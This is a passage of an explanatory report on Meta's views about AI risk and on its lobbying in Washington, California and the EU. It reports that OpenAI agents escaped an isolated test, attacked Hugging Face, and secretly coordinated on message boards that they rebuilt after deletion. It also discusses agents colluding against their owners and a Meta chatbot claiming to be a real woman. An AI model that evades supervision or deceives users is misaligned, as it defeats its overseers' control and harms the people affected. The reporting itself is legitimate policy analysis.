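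LeCun replied that designers would add a penalty for disabling the switch, and would have to be extraordinarily stupid not to. His objective-driven AI was based on this idea. But his reply implies that the wrong objective could be dangerous, so the dispute is about how hard it is to get the objective right. In August 2025, when Hinton suggested giving AI something like a mother's instinct to protect her child, LeCun called this a simplified version of his own proposal.

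Bengio added that someone might deliberately give an AI system a destructive goal. LeCun answered that good people would have better AI to stop it, much as societies have police. Zuckerberg later based his own argument on this idea.

LeCun also said that existing systems were far from capable enough to be a threat. In 2024 he told *The Wall Street Journal* that talk of an existential threat was "complete B.S." The International AI Safety Report 2026, which Bengio chairs, partly supports LeCun's view. According to Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence*, the report's experts found that current systems could not evade monitoring, follow long-term plans and resist shutdown well enough to escape human control. Bengio replies that nobody knows when systems with these abilities will arrive, and that new laws and safety methods may take years, so waiting for proof of danger could leave too little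 time.

The evidence on this point has also changed. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be in an isolated test attacked Hugging Face. Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon* reports that OpenAI's agents had coordinated through secret message boards and rebuilt the boards after the company deleted them. This is a form of evading supervision, though it is a long way from taking over the world.

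LeCun's third argument compares AI with aircraft. In May 2024 he wrote that nobody in 1925 could have made long-haul jets safe, because the turbojet did not exist yet. Engineers made flying safe gradually, as they built better planes. Most AI failures so far fit this comparison, since developers can study a bad answer and retrain the model. But aviation engineers learned much of what they know from crashes, each of which killed a limited number of people and left others free to investigate. Developers might not get a second attempt with an AI system that could copy itself and resist correction. Aviation is also among the most heavily regulated industries, while LeCun wanted governments to regulate AI products and leave research alone.

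LeCun still holds these views after leaving Meta. If he is right that language models are a dead end, any dangerous AI will need a different design. He hopes to develop such a design at AMI Labs, with guardrails from the start. But his argument gives little reason to think the models Meta is building now are safe if he is wrong about language models.

### Zuckerberg from 2017 to 2025

Zuckerberg used to be even more dismissive. In July 2017 Elon Musk told American state governors that AI was a fundamental risk to civilisation. About a week later, Zuckerberg called such doomsday scenarios "pretty irresponsible" on Facebook Live. He said AI would prevent car accidents and help doctors diagnose diseases, so slowing it down would lead to more deaths. Musk replied on Twitter that Zuckerberg's understanding was "limited". Zuckerberg was mostly talking about the narrow systems of the time, while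 Musk was worried about far more capable ones.

By July 2025 Zuckerberg was trying to build those more capable systems. In his "Personal Superintelligence" letter, reproduced in SVDaily's *Zuckerberg Promotes Superintelligence at Meta* (2025), he wrote that superintelligence was "now in sight" and that Meta's AI systems had begun to improve themselves, slowly but undeniably. He wanted each person to direct their own superintelligence. He claimed that others in the industry wanted to automate all valuable work centrally and leave humanity to live on "a dole of its output".

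The letter mentioned "novel safety concerns" without naming any, and promised care about which models to open-source. Fortune (2025) pointed out that Zuckerberg had already said on a podcast in 2024, while promoting open release, that a significant change in AI's abilities might make such release unsafe.

### The case for many superintelligences

In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* (10 August 2026), Zuckerberg explained what he thought the danger was. He argued that people want different things, so no single system can serve everyone's values at once. Whoever built one superintelligence to look after humanity would have to favour some people's values over others'. He concluded that there is "no such thing as a singular benevolent superintelligence", however good the engineering.

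His alternative is a balance of power, as in a democracy. He argues that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would win even when in the wrong, but if everyone had one, trials would be fairer than they are today. He makes the same argument about cybersecurity and business. Billions of people would have agents that pursue their owners' goals, and several laboratories would build models with different values, so no person, company, government or AI system could dominate the rest.

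Zuckerberg wants alignment to mean that an agent shares its owner's goals, within legal and safety limits, rather than its developer's opinions. He complains about a model that refused to help with a letter to a school's prospective parents on the grounds that standardised testing is unethical.

He is right that making AI obedient doesn't settle whom it should obey. A superintelligence perfectly controlled by a dictator could be terrifying. Even Platformer, which calls the essay "facile" and self-serving, agrees that concentrated AI power is frightening.

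But Meta would not be giving people as much power as the essay suggests, because most of these agents would run in data centres belonging to Meta and a few other companies, which could change them or switch them off. Daly, in *The Future is for Everyone Meta*, calls this arrangement "a terminal to the king's computer". Publishing a model's weights does give people control, but Meta now keeps its most powerful models closed.

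### When attack is easier than defence

A courtroom is an unusually favorable example for Zuckerberg's argument because each side can answer the other, a judge decides, and the loser can often appeal. Victims of an engineered virus would have no such chance to respond. The virus could spread while scientists were still designing a vaccine, and they would then have to test it, manufacture it and deliver it to billions of people.

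Suppose a billion people have an agent that could help create such a virus, and one in 10 million of them tries. That makes 100 attempts. If defenders stop each one with 99% probability, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.99^100 = 63%

Giving the other 999,999,900 people equally good agents helps only if those agents make defence almost perfect.

Zuckerberg replies that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades but have rarely done so, perhaps because there is little money in it. He wants governments to control dangerous materials and approve new treatments faster, and thinks laboratories should keep reducing biological and chemical risks in their models. He would change the strategy if harmful cases began to appear. Controlling materials is sensible, since instructions for making a compound are useless without them. But attacks may have been rare partly because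 they took expertise, and a superintelligent agent would supply that expertise. Platformer objects that he never explains how his approach would deal with a harm too large to learn from afterwards.

His argument works better for cybersecurity, where defenders can use the same models as attackers to fix faults first. After the July attack, Hugging Face found that closed tools, including Anthropic's Claude Opus, treated its attack logs as potentially malicious. The company analysed the logs with GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model it could run itself, according to The Indian Express' *Personal AI for everyone, billions for data centres*.

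Repairs still take time, and an attacker needs only one system that nobody has fixed. Zuckerberg seems to recognise this, since he proposes giving the government unfinished versions of new models so that engineers can protect critical systems before the public release. Giving defenders this head start is safer than releasing a model to everyone at once.

### Races and self-improvement

Zuckerberg relies on competition between laboratories for safety, but competition also gives each laboratory a reason to hurry. He writes that even a two-month lead is "incredibly valuable" and that delaying American releases by a month could help foreign rivals. Yank-Jacobs (2026) argues in *Mark Zuckerberg’s race to the bottom* that Meta's models are now good enough to put real pressure on its competitors. If Meta gains ground by putting speed before safeguards, a more careful company risks falling behind.

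The pressure is greatest with recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. Zuckerberg says that once this is possible, any laboratory that doesn't devote substantial computing power to it will inevitably fall behind. He also warns that a self-improving system might get 100 times as much intelligence from each gigawatt of power and become the single dominant superintelligence he wants to prevent. He proposes that companies give some computing power to self-improvement and the "significant majority" to people's own goals.

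A majority of the computers may not be enough, by his own figure. Let f be the share used for self-improvement, and suppose those computers become 100 times as productive while the rest stay the same. The self-improving systems then have this share of the total effective computing power:

100f / (100f + 1 − f)

Their share is about 50% if f is 1%, and 92% if f is 10%, even though people still direct nine-tenths of the machines in the second case. The pledge would work if developers quickly passed each improvement on to everyone's agents, because both groups would then be equally productive and people's share would return to nine-tenths. Zuckerberg says that AI companies copy one another's innovations within months, which gives some reason for hope, but a system that improves itself every week could get far ahead in that time.

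### Agents that nobody controls

The balance also depends on agents doing what their owners want. Zuckerberg argues that people won't adopt agents they can't trust, so if billions are using them, alignment must "by definition" be solved. But people can trust a system that doesn't deserve it, as Thongbue Wongbandue did when he believed Meta's chatbot was a real woman because it told him so. Years of reliably booking flights also provide little evidence of how an agent would behave if it could gain power by deceiving its owner, since that situation would rarely or never have come up.

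A billion agents also would not necessarily be independent checks. Most would be copies of a few models, so a flaw from training could appear in all of them at once. They might also cooperate, as OpenAI's agents did on their message boards. Having several laboratories would help with shared flaws, but agents from different companies could still make deals with each other at their owners' expense.

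Zuckerberg says self-improving AI would "by definition" be pursuing its own goals. He does not consider this inherently harmful as long as people hold more power overall. If the AI began to behave badly, he thinks laboratories should coordinate and adjust. That would require them to notice the problem in time and cooperate just when each had the most to gain from continuing.

Critics of the essay don't agree on an alternative. Daly objects that Zuckerberg offers only two choices, control by an elite or distribution by Meta. Daly argues that governments could also require independent audits, regulate high-risk uses and make companies pay for the harm they cause. Zuckerberg does call for independent oversight in the essay, and announces a new role for Meta's board in model releases. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, told Fortune (2026)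 that Meta's path would end in "human replacement and disempowerment". He wants governments to arrange a pause in advanced AI development.

### Incentives instead of a joint slowdown

A month later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that companies and countries coordinate a slowdown. Sam Altman and Musk quickly supported him. Zuckerberg did not, as the Associated Press reported in *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026). In his 15 September post, Zuckerberg (2026) wrote that every laboratory could already choose its own safe pace. He argued that customers would reject agents that disobeyed them, and that companies would face "significant liability" if their models caused harm. He said Meta had delayed its Muse agent for months without first asking anyone else to do the same.

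The delay shows that a company can act alone, at least for a product whose faults would hurt its own customers. But a customer who wants help with a cyberattack will be happy with an agent that obeys, and the victims have no say in which agent the attacker buys.

Liability does give companies a reason to consider those victims, but no court could compensate anyone after human extinction, and even in a smaller disaster the incentive is too weak if the damage exceeds what a company can pay. Suppose a release has a 0.1% chance of causing $20 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $20 billion, but a company worth $2 trillion can't lose more than that $2 trillion, so its own expected loss is at most $2 billion. It therefore has a financial reason to spend only a tenth as much on prevention as the risk would justify.

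Wang supported Zuckerberg at the time. According to Asianet Newsable's *META’s Zuckerberg, Wang Push Back On Calls To Slow AI Progress*, he too asked for outside evaluators and said labs faced liability. He also called racing towards recursive self-improvement "one of the riskiest pathways" to losing control of powerful models.

### Wang: "Superintelligence is arriving"

Wang sounded much more alarmed on 22 November 2026. Two days earlier, Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge had announced a proof, made with Anthropic's Claude model, of the Riemann Hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers. The proof had passed several important computer checks, and independent mathematicians thought it was almost certainly valid, according to The Free Press Journal's *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'*.

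Wang responded with an essay on X. *Superintelligence is arriving* (Raj, 2026) describes how Wang traced the change to December 2024, when OpenAI's o3 model began solving the hardest problems in a mathematics contest for American high-school students. Wang thought those problems already demanded more raw intelligence than most people's jobs do. In his view, the models lacked specialist knowledge and the ability to carry out long tasks, but had since made great progress on both. He reasoned that if a model could now prove the Riemann Hypothesis, it was intelligent enough to automate AI research, which he considered much less demanding. It would then become superhuman at improving itself, and progress in biology, weapons and economics could move too fast for people to understand or monitor.

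He found it hard to imagine humanity controlling "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement" or a superintelligence 1,000 times smarter and more capable than people in every field. He also criticised colleagues in the industry for assuming that superintelligence was inevitable and that the only problem left was to make it safe.

The step from mathematics to AI research is less certain than Wang suggests. A computer can check a formal proof, but researchers have to test a new training method by running experiments, which take time and expensive chips. Wang lists experimentation among the remaining gaps. If experiments take half of a research project's time, making the thinking 1,000 times faster only doubles the overall speed. Better ideas could reduce the number of experiments, though, so this casts more doubt on his timing than on his conclusion.

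Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *'Superintelligence is arriving'* that the essay had more than 8 million views within half a day. Jon Favreau, Barack Obama's former speechwriter, said elected leaders should do everything possible to stop the companies from handing control to machines. The conservative broadcaster Megyn Kelly asked how many more warnings it would take. A congresswoman quoted in Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow as Meta Chief Warns* (2026) asked a similar question and demanded regulation.

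Wang called for "meaningfully different actions" from the industry's default path but did not propose a specific limit. The Free Press Journal noted that he didn't say whether Meta was on that path. In a follow-up quoted by ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026), he said that leaders of other laboratories had already made many of the same points, and that his own point was that the path was "not inevitable". He defended Meta's record by citing the Muse delay, the company's growing investment in safety, the voluntary accord AI companies signed in September, and Zuckerberg's call to use most computing power for serving people.

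OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made a more concrete proposal at about the same time. Asianet Newsable's *After Blockbuster Anthropic IPO, OpenAI Wants AI Rivals To Agree* reports that he wanted developers to agree on limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next token. Lower perplexity is better. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 25% has a perplexity of 4, and one that gives 50% has a perplexity of 2. Developers would not go past an agreed level until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Companies might measure perplexity differently or argue about the threshold, but outsiders could at least check whether a company had crossed it. "Significant majority" is much harder to check, because a company could claim to meet it with 60% of its computers or with 95%.

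### Has Meta changed its mind?

Neither Wang nor Zuckerberg has called for an immediate ban on recursive self-improvement, though some readers took Wang's essay to mean that Meta supports one. Euronews' *Meta advierte contra ceder el control humano a la superinteligencia* (2026) and Sfrijan (2026), in *Șeful AI de la Meta, despre viitorul omenirii*, both reported a warning against giving up human control rather than a call for a ban. In August Zuckerberg explicitly accepted some self-improvement so that Meta could stay competitive, and Wang endorsed the same division of computing power in his follow-up.

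Meta's view of the danger has changed a great deal. Zuckerberg called fears of catastrophe irresponsible in 2017, but in 2026 he described how a self-improving system could overpower everyone else. LeCun, the company's best-known sceptic of such fears, has left. Some Meta researchers would go further than Zuckerberg. Platformer reports that Dawn Song, Meta's vice-president of AI research, was among more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies who signed a statement in July 2026 asking the American government to develop a framework for slowing AI development.

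Zuckerberg and Wang present themselves as allies, and they agree about racing towards self-improvement. But Wang's second conclusion is a serious problem for Zuckerberg's plan. If people can't control a superintelligence 1,000 times more capable than they are, giving one to every person doesn't give them power over it. Zuckerberg could answer that agents would keep one another in check, or that Meta would stop well short of that level, though neither man has said where.

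## What has Meta asked of American lawmakers?

When Meta first told the US government what it wanted from AI law, it was still publishing the weights of its best models, and it mainly wanted that to stay legal. It has since fought a California safety bill, pushed for a single set of national rules and put $65 million into state elections.

### The federal study of open weights

In December 2023, IBM and Meta launched the AI Alliance, a group that promotes open AI, with more than 50 founding members and collaborators. A few weeks earlier, President Biden had ordered a study of models whose weights anyone can download. The NTIA, the federal telecommunications agency that ran the study, took public comments until 27 March 2024.

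Meta (2024) asked the agency to recommend as few limits on open weights as possible. It also wanted the government to develop common tests for AI models, and Congress to pass a bipartisan law making standards consistent nationwide. But it advised against "hard law at this time", arguing that rules written before the tests existed would soon be out of date. Together, these requests would have left developers in every state with mostly voluntary commitments, at least for a while.

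Biden's order had set a reporting threshold of 10^26 training operations. Meta objected that compute is a poor guide to risk, because small fine-tuned models could become dangerous too. Llama 4 Maverick later gave this argument some support by outscoring Llama 3.1 405B with far less compute, not counting the compute for its teacher model. However, a developer knows roughly how much compute it will use before training starts, and a threshold only has to identify the models that need close testing.

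Meta also acknowledged that some models should stay private. It had restricted access to Audiobox, which generates speech, because people could use it to impersonate others. It added that publishing a very expensive model might not "make business sense", two years before it kept Muse Spark closed.

### Why Meta opposed SB 1047

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047. A California Assembly committee's analysis describes a version that covered models trained with at least $100 million of computing power. Their developers would have to plan for safety before training, then assess the risks and submit to outside audits before release. The bill also protected whistleblowers.

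Meta had not spoken out on a state AI bill before, but it wrote to Wiener that June. Rob Sherman, its deputy chief privacy officer for policy, complained of "a mandate to meet standards that don't exist", the Washington Examiner reported in *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. He also argued that the bill would make developers liable for scenarios they could not prevent and so discourage them from publishing their models, according to *Big Tech and the little guy* (2024).

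A developer can't supervise or switch off copies of a model that other people have downloaded. Yet the AI Alliance's *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047* explained that an early version of the bill required developers to be able to shut down a model and everything derived from it. Developers could seek an exemption for a model without hazardous capabilities, but the bill counted capabilities that outside experts could add by fine-tuning. Few developers could have ruled those out before training began.

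Liability is a separate problem. If 1,000 companies run modified copies of a model, and each copy has a one-in-10,000 chance per year of contributing to a $500 million disaster, the expected damage is $50 million a year. A developer that gave the model away and then had to pay for that damage might well keep its next model closed.

Someone suffers that damage whether or not the developer pays for it, and a developer that never pays has less reason to consider the damage before publishing. But the developer doesn't collect most of the benefits of a free model either. If the 1,000 companies gain $200 million a year from it, making the developer pay for all the harm could prevent a release that does more good than harm.

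Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, shared some of Meta's concerns. In a letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats, she warned that companies might withhold models from Californians, as Meta had recently done with multimodal models in Europe. Meta said little about the whistleblower protections, according to Local News Matters' *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI regulation* (2024). Those protections would not have stopped anyone from publishing weights.

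### Wiener's reply and the veto

Wiener answered that the bill did not cover start-ups or ban open source. "I support open source," he told a sceptical audience at the start-up investor Y Combinator, according to Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models*. He also said some people in the industry opposed any AI regulation.

Senator Wiener changed the bill to meet part of the objection. By August, the shutdown rule applied only to a model "in your possession", according to his office's *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (2024). Another amendment shifted responsibility to anyone who spent at least $10 million fine-tuning a covered model. He also dropped criminal penalties and required developers to take "reasonable care", a more familiar legal standard than the "reasonable assurance" in earlier drafts.

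These changes solved the shutdown problem but left much of the liability problem. Stanford researchers spent less than $600 building Alpaca from Llama, far below $10 million, so under such a rule the original developer would have remained responsible for most modified copies. But the developer would have had to show that it took reasonable care, which is much easier than guaranteeing that nobody would misuse them.

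SB 1047 also used the threshold of 10^26 operations. Training Llama 3.1 405B had taken only 38% of that, so the bill mattered to Meta mainly because of the larger models the company planned to build.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He said that regulating only the largest models could give people a false sense of security when smaller ones might be just as dangerous, an argument close to Meta's objection to compute thresholds.

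### One national law or fifty state laws

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, mainly required the largest developers to disclose their safety practices and report serious incidents. Unlike SB 1047, it did not require developers to keep the ability to shut a model down, according to a second California Assembly committee analysis. Newsom signed it in September 2025, and a Meta spokesman called it a positive step.

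In New York, the AI Alliance paid for advertisements against the RAISE Act, another safety law for large developers, which takes effect in January 2027. Meta is one of the group's many members, so the advertisements are weaker evidence of Meta's position than its own letter about SB 1047. In Illinois, Meta's clearest intervention has been its spending on state legislative elections.

Meta would rather deal with Congress than with state legislatures. In June 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that lobbyists for Meta, Amazon, Google and Microsoft were urging the Senate to bar states from regulating AI for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the proposal from a budget bill. That September, Meta announced a new political committee for state races, and its vice-president of public policy, Brian Rice, complained of a "growing patchwork of inconsistent regulations", Quartz reported.

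Companies would waste money if 50 states each required a different test for the same danger, and small developers would find it hardest to keep up. This is a reason for Congress to pass a good national standard before it overrides the states. If Congress only bans state laws, it replaces inconsistent rules with none. Congress has often failed to fill such gaps, and it had still not passed a general data-privacy law when California was debating SB 1047.

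### Llama and the military

In its 2024 comments, Meta told the NTIA that if the United States restricted open models, other countries would supply them instead, possibly with censorship built in. Meta wanted developers around the world to build on American technology.

On 1 November 2024, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some at institutions linked to the People's Liberation Army, had built a military chatbot called ChatBIT from an older Llama model with 13 billion weights. They had fine-tuned the model on about 100,000 records of military dialogue. Meta said the researchers had broken its rules, which banned military use. It also said one outdated American model hardly mattered when China was investing more than a trillion dollars in AI.

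Three days later, Meta announced that it was making Llama available to US defence and national-security agencies and their contractors, including Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Anduril. Meta had more than a dozen partners ready, so it had probably started preparing the announcement before the Reuters report, even though the timing made it look like a response.

Meta was right that ChatBIT was a weak example of military danger. A model of that size was far behind the best available, and the researchers could have started from a Chinese model. But the licence's ban on military use had not stopped researchers tied to China's army, while American agencies that respected it had to wait for Meta's permission.

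Meta's argument about competition has become harder to apply since Chinese developers overtook Llama. The United States had not restricted open weights, and that was not enough to keep Llama ahead. A new restriction could still hurt Muse Spark Open, which competes directly with Kimi and GLM.

Zuckerberg does support one kind of restriction, limits on selling advanced chips to China. He praised them in his August 2026 essay for slowing foreign laboratories, according to Griffin and Wagner's *5 key takeaways from Mark Zuckerberg's 6,500-word manifesto on AI*. Open weights partly undo this effect, because anyone in China could download Llama 3.1 405B without owning the chips needed to train it. They would still need some chips to run it and many more to train a successor.

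### The White House accord

Zuckerberg's proposal to give the government early access to unfinished models would not replace tests of the final version, because developers add some abilities late in training.

On 29 September, two weeks after rejecting calls for an industry-wide slowdown, he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. NDTV (2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement that includes internal and external reviews of the technology. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and that Trump planned to name someone to oversee it.

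Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Anastasakos, 2026, *Zuckerberg’s $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn*), but no law enforces it. An overseer without legal powers can criticise a company but can't fine it or stop a release. The Federal Trade Commission might be able to act if a company falsely told customers it was following the accord, but not if it openly withdrew. The arrangement is close to what Meta requested in 2024, with shared national expectations but no binding law.

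### Lobbying and elections

Meta reported spending about $24.4 million on federal lobbying in 2024 on all issues, including AI. In the first quarter of 2026, Meta and five other technology companies together employed 307 lobbyists, according to a count by the campaign group Issue One in The Reform Compass' *Paying for Power*.

Federal law bars corporations from donating to federal candidates, as Meta explains in its account of its political activity, but a company-run committee can donate money contributed by employees. From 2021 to 2026, Meta's committee gave $663,200 to 148 current members of Congress, with 46% going to Democrats and 52% to Republicans, according to contributions.fyi's *Meta Platforms, Inc*.

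The company has spent far more on state politics, where it can use its own money. In September 2025 it gave $45 million to the American Technology Excellence Project, a committee that can operate in many states. It put another $20 million into a California committee, Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across California, or META California. *Meta Funnels $65M Into California Super PACs to Boost Tech-Friendly Candidates* (Freeman, 2026) reports that the larger committee had spent only about $329,000 by the end of 2025.

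In February 2026 Meta added two committees, Forge the Future Project to support Republicans and Making Our Tomorrow to support Democrats. The original two committees account for the full $65 million, so the new ones apparently drew on the same money. The Decoder's *Meta pours $65 million into state elections to back AI-friendly politicians* reported that spending began with Republicans in Texas, where Meta was building three AI data centres, and at least four legislative races in Illinois.

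That summer Meta took back $25 million of its original contributions, $22 million from the American Technology Excellence Project and $3 million from the California committee, leaving $40 million. Anastasakos, drawing on The New York Times, reports that a spokesperson called the refunds "adjustments" and did not explain them. The California committee spent about $1.2 million supporting Xavier Becerra, the Democratic candidate for governor.

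Democrats won control of Congress in November, and *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that well-funded pro-AI groups struggled to turn their money into victories. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that the Democrat Gina Hinojosa won the Texas governorship after campaigning on voters' unease about data centres. Her win was a bad sign for Meta's plans in Texas, but it doesn't show how well Meta's committees did, because they had backed candidates in primaries and state legislative races.

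Win rates can also mislead. Leading the Future, a separate pro-industry group funded by the investor Marc Andreessen and others, backed 48 congressional candidates, and 41 won, compared with 10 of 17 for Public First, which wants stricter AI rules. But NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* points out that many of Leading the Future's candidates had safe seats. They would probably have won without its help.

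The results raised doubts inside Meta about its closeness to Trump. The company had given $1 million to his inaugural fund and $5 million towards his White House ballroom, and agreed to pay $22 million to his presidential library as part of a lawsuit settlement. Hindustan Times' *She Brought Meta and Trump Together* reports that some employees thought Dina Powell McCormick, Meta's president and its main contact with the White House, had leaned too far towards the Republicans. Meta has also given millions to nonprofits linked to Democrats, and it invited prominent Democrats to an event in Washington soon after the election.

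Meta has long wanted Congress to set the rules for AI. Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, won a seat in the House of Representatives with Public First's support and will now have a vote on those rules.

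## Why has Meta clashed with European regulators over AI?

The European Union already had strict data-protection and competition laws when Meta began building chatbots, and it added the AI Act in 2024. Meta has had a separate dispute under each of the three. In Washington, it has mostly argued about laws that had not yet been passed.

### Training on Europeans' posts

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a company needs a legal basis to use personal data. One basis is consent. Another is "legitimate interest", which lets the company use the data without asking permission if it can show that its aim is lawful, that it needs the data, and that people's rights do not outweigh the aim. People can still object, and the company must then stop using their data unless it has compelling reasons to continue.

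The choice of legal basis matters because few people change their settings. If only 5% of users respond, Meta can use posts from 5% of them when it has to ask for consent, and from 95% when users have to object.

In May 2024 Meta began telling Europeans that from 26 June it would train AI on their public posts, citing legitimate interest as its legal basis. Anyone who objected had to explain how the training would affect them. The Austrian privacy group noyb complained to the authorities in 11 countries. It cited a 2023 judgment in which the EU's highest court rejected that basis for Meta's personalised advertising. It also argued that people cannot remove their data from a trained model. Meta said that its AI needed European posts to understand local languages and humour, and that Google and OpenAI had already trained on Europeans' data.

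The Irish Data Protection Commission supervises Meta because the company's European headquarters are in Dublin. It asked Meta to wait, and on 14 June Meta paused its plans, calling this "a step backwards for European innovation".

The Irish regulator then asked the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, for a common position. In its December 2024 opinion, the board accepted that legitimate interest could justify training an AI model, depending on whether the developer could manage with less personal data and whether people could reasonably expect their data to be used this way. It also warned that unlawful training could make it unlawful to use the finished model. The board did not assess Meta's own plans.

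In April 2025 Meta announced that it would start training its AI after all, using adults' public posts and comments and people's conversations with Meta AI. It simplified the objection form and promised to honour every objection. A German consumer organisation, Verbraucherzentrale NRW, asked the Higher Regional Court in Cologne to stop the training. The court refused on 23 May. It found that Meta had no equally effective way to reach its goal with less data, and that Meta's interest outweighed users' interests because the posts were already public and users could object or make them private. Meta began training four days later.

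An objection covers only what a person posts from their own account. If a friend posts a photo of someone who has objected, Meta can still use the photo. People who have never had an account can also appear in other people's posts.

The Irish regulator let the training go ahead but told Meta to report that autumn on how well its safeguards worked. In August 2025 a court in Schleswig-Holstein rejected a request for an injunction from SOMI, a Dutch foundation, because the matter was not urgent. Both German courts ruled only on emergency orders, so neither settled whether the training is lawful. Meta has continued to use this kind of data, and its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Muse Spark confirms that it trained the model on data from Facebook and Instagram and on people's conversations with its AI.

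### The code Meta refused to sign

The AI Act has its own rules for general-purpose models, which can do many tasks. Every developer must document its models, have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattacks, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*.

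A model falls into this second group if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Llama 3.1 405B took almost four times that many. Muse Wonder almost certainly exceeds the threshold too, because Meta trained it at Prometheus, a gigawatt data centre with enough power for roughly 700,000 chips like those used for Llama 3.1. That many chips could do 10^25 operations in about ten hours.

The AI Act exempts open-source models without systemic risk from some documentation requirements. However, the Commission's guidelines exclude models whose licences have a user limit, such as Llama's 700 million.

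In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code of practice on how developers could meet these duties. Meta refused to sign, and Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, wrote that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" (Iyer, 2025, *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI code of practice*). He said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. He also thought it would "stunt" companies, according to a CNBC report quoted by Geek News Central (2025). ASML and Airbus, two of Europe's largest technology companies, had joined a call for a two-year delay.

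Kaplan gave no examples in his statement, but the code's copyright chapter supports part of his complaint. The Act requires a copyright policy, while the code specifies what the policy should include, such as a commitment to keep web crawlers off sites that courts or authorities have identified as persistent copyright infringers. That commitment would be awkward for Meta, which was defending its use of LibGen in American courts, though Kaplan did not give this as a reason.

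Meta's main competitors accepted the code. The Commission's page, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, lists 21 full signatories, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter.

The law still applies in full to Meta, even though it refused to sign the code. Signatories can show that they comply with the law by following the code, and the European Commission focuses on checking that they follow it. According to the Commission's *General FAQ* on signing, other developers must report their own measures to its AI Office and explain why they are sufficient, for example by comparing them with the code. They can also expect more requests for information and for access to their models.

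Meta keeps more freedom to choose its methods this way, but the AI Office has to work harder to judge them. Soares (2026) reported in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that the office had 38 people working on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. These staff have to cover every developer on the European market.

### Compliance since August 2026

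On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to demand documents, test models, order changes and impose fines. The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Meta, the maximum would be about $6 billion, based on its 2025 revenue.

The measures that Meta reports to the AI Office are not public, so outsiders have to judge its compliance mainly by what it publishes, including its own framework for severe risks and its training-data summaries. The summaries are meant to help copyright holders exercise their rights, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on training data.

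An author would learn little from Meta's training-data summary for Muse Spark. Meta describes its data in general terms instead of naming the large public datasets requested on the form, and it refers readers to a page about its crawlers instead of listing the main websites crawled. It gives the same broad figure, more than 10 trillion tokens, for text, for images and video, and for audio. It also dates the latest training data to June 2026, two months after the model's release, without explaining which version that applies to.

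*Muse Spark* (2026), an assessment by the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, gave the summary a C for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. Meta scored 86% for transparency about user data but only 16% for its account of synthetic data, meaning text and images generated by other AI models.

The AI Office sent its first formal questions on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they prevent theft and work with outside testers. The Commission did not name them, and Meta did not immediately say whether it was one. More than 30 companies that had not published a training summary or had ignored informal requests received separate questions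 about copyright. Meta had published a summary, though a thin one. In November, Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

Meta has been more willing to cooperate on labelling. In July 2026 it signed a separate code, which covers the Act's rules on marking AI-generated content. Signatories must put signed metadata and an invisible watermark in images, audio and video, and offer a free tool for detecting these marks (PPC Land, 2026). In *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, Reinisch (2026) presented the decision as a continuation of the labelling Meta began in 2024, but warned against "additional regulatory complexity". Meta probably found this code easier to accept because it does not cover how the company trains its models or where it gets the data.

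### Rival chatbots on WhatsApp

WhatsApp has a service that lets businesses exchange messages with customers through their own software. OpenAI, Microsoft, Perplexity and several smaller companies used it to offer chatbots inside WhatsApp. Meta had encouraged this and given some of the companies technical help, according to Mondaq's *Turkish Competition Board Imposes Interim Measures On Meta Over WhatsApp Access Restrictions*.

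On 15 October 2025 Meta banned companies from using WhatsApp's business service if AI was the main thing they offered. An airline could still answer passengers with a chatbot, even one built on OpenAI's technology, but OpenAI could not offer ChatGPT itself. AI companies already offering chatbots on WhatsApp had to remove them by 15 January 2026, while Meta's own assistant, Meta AI, remained available.

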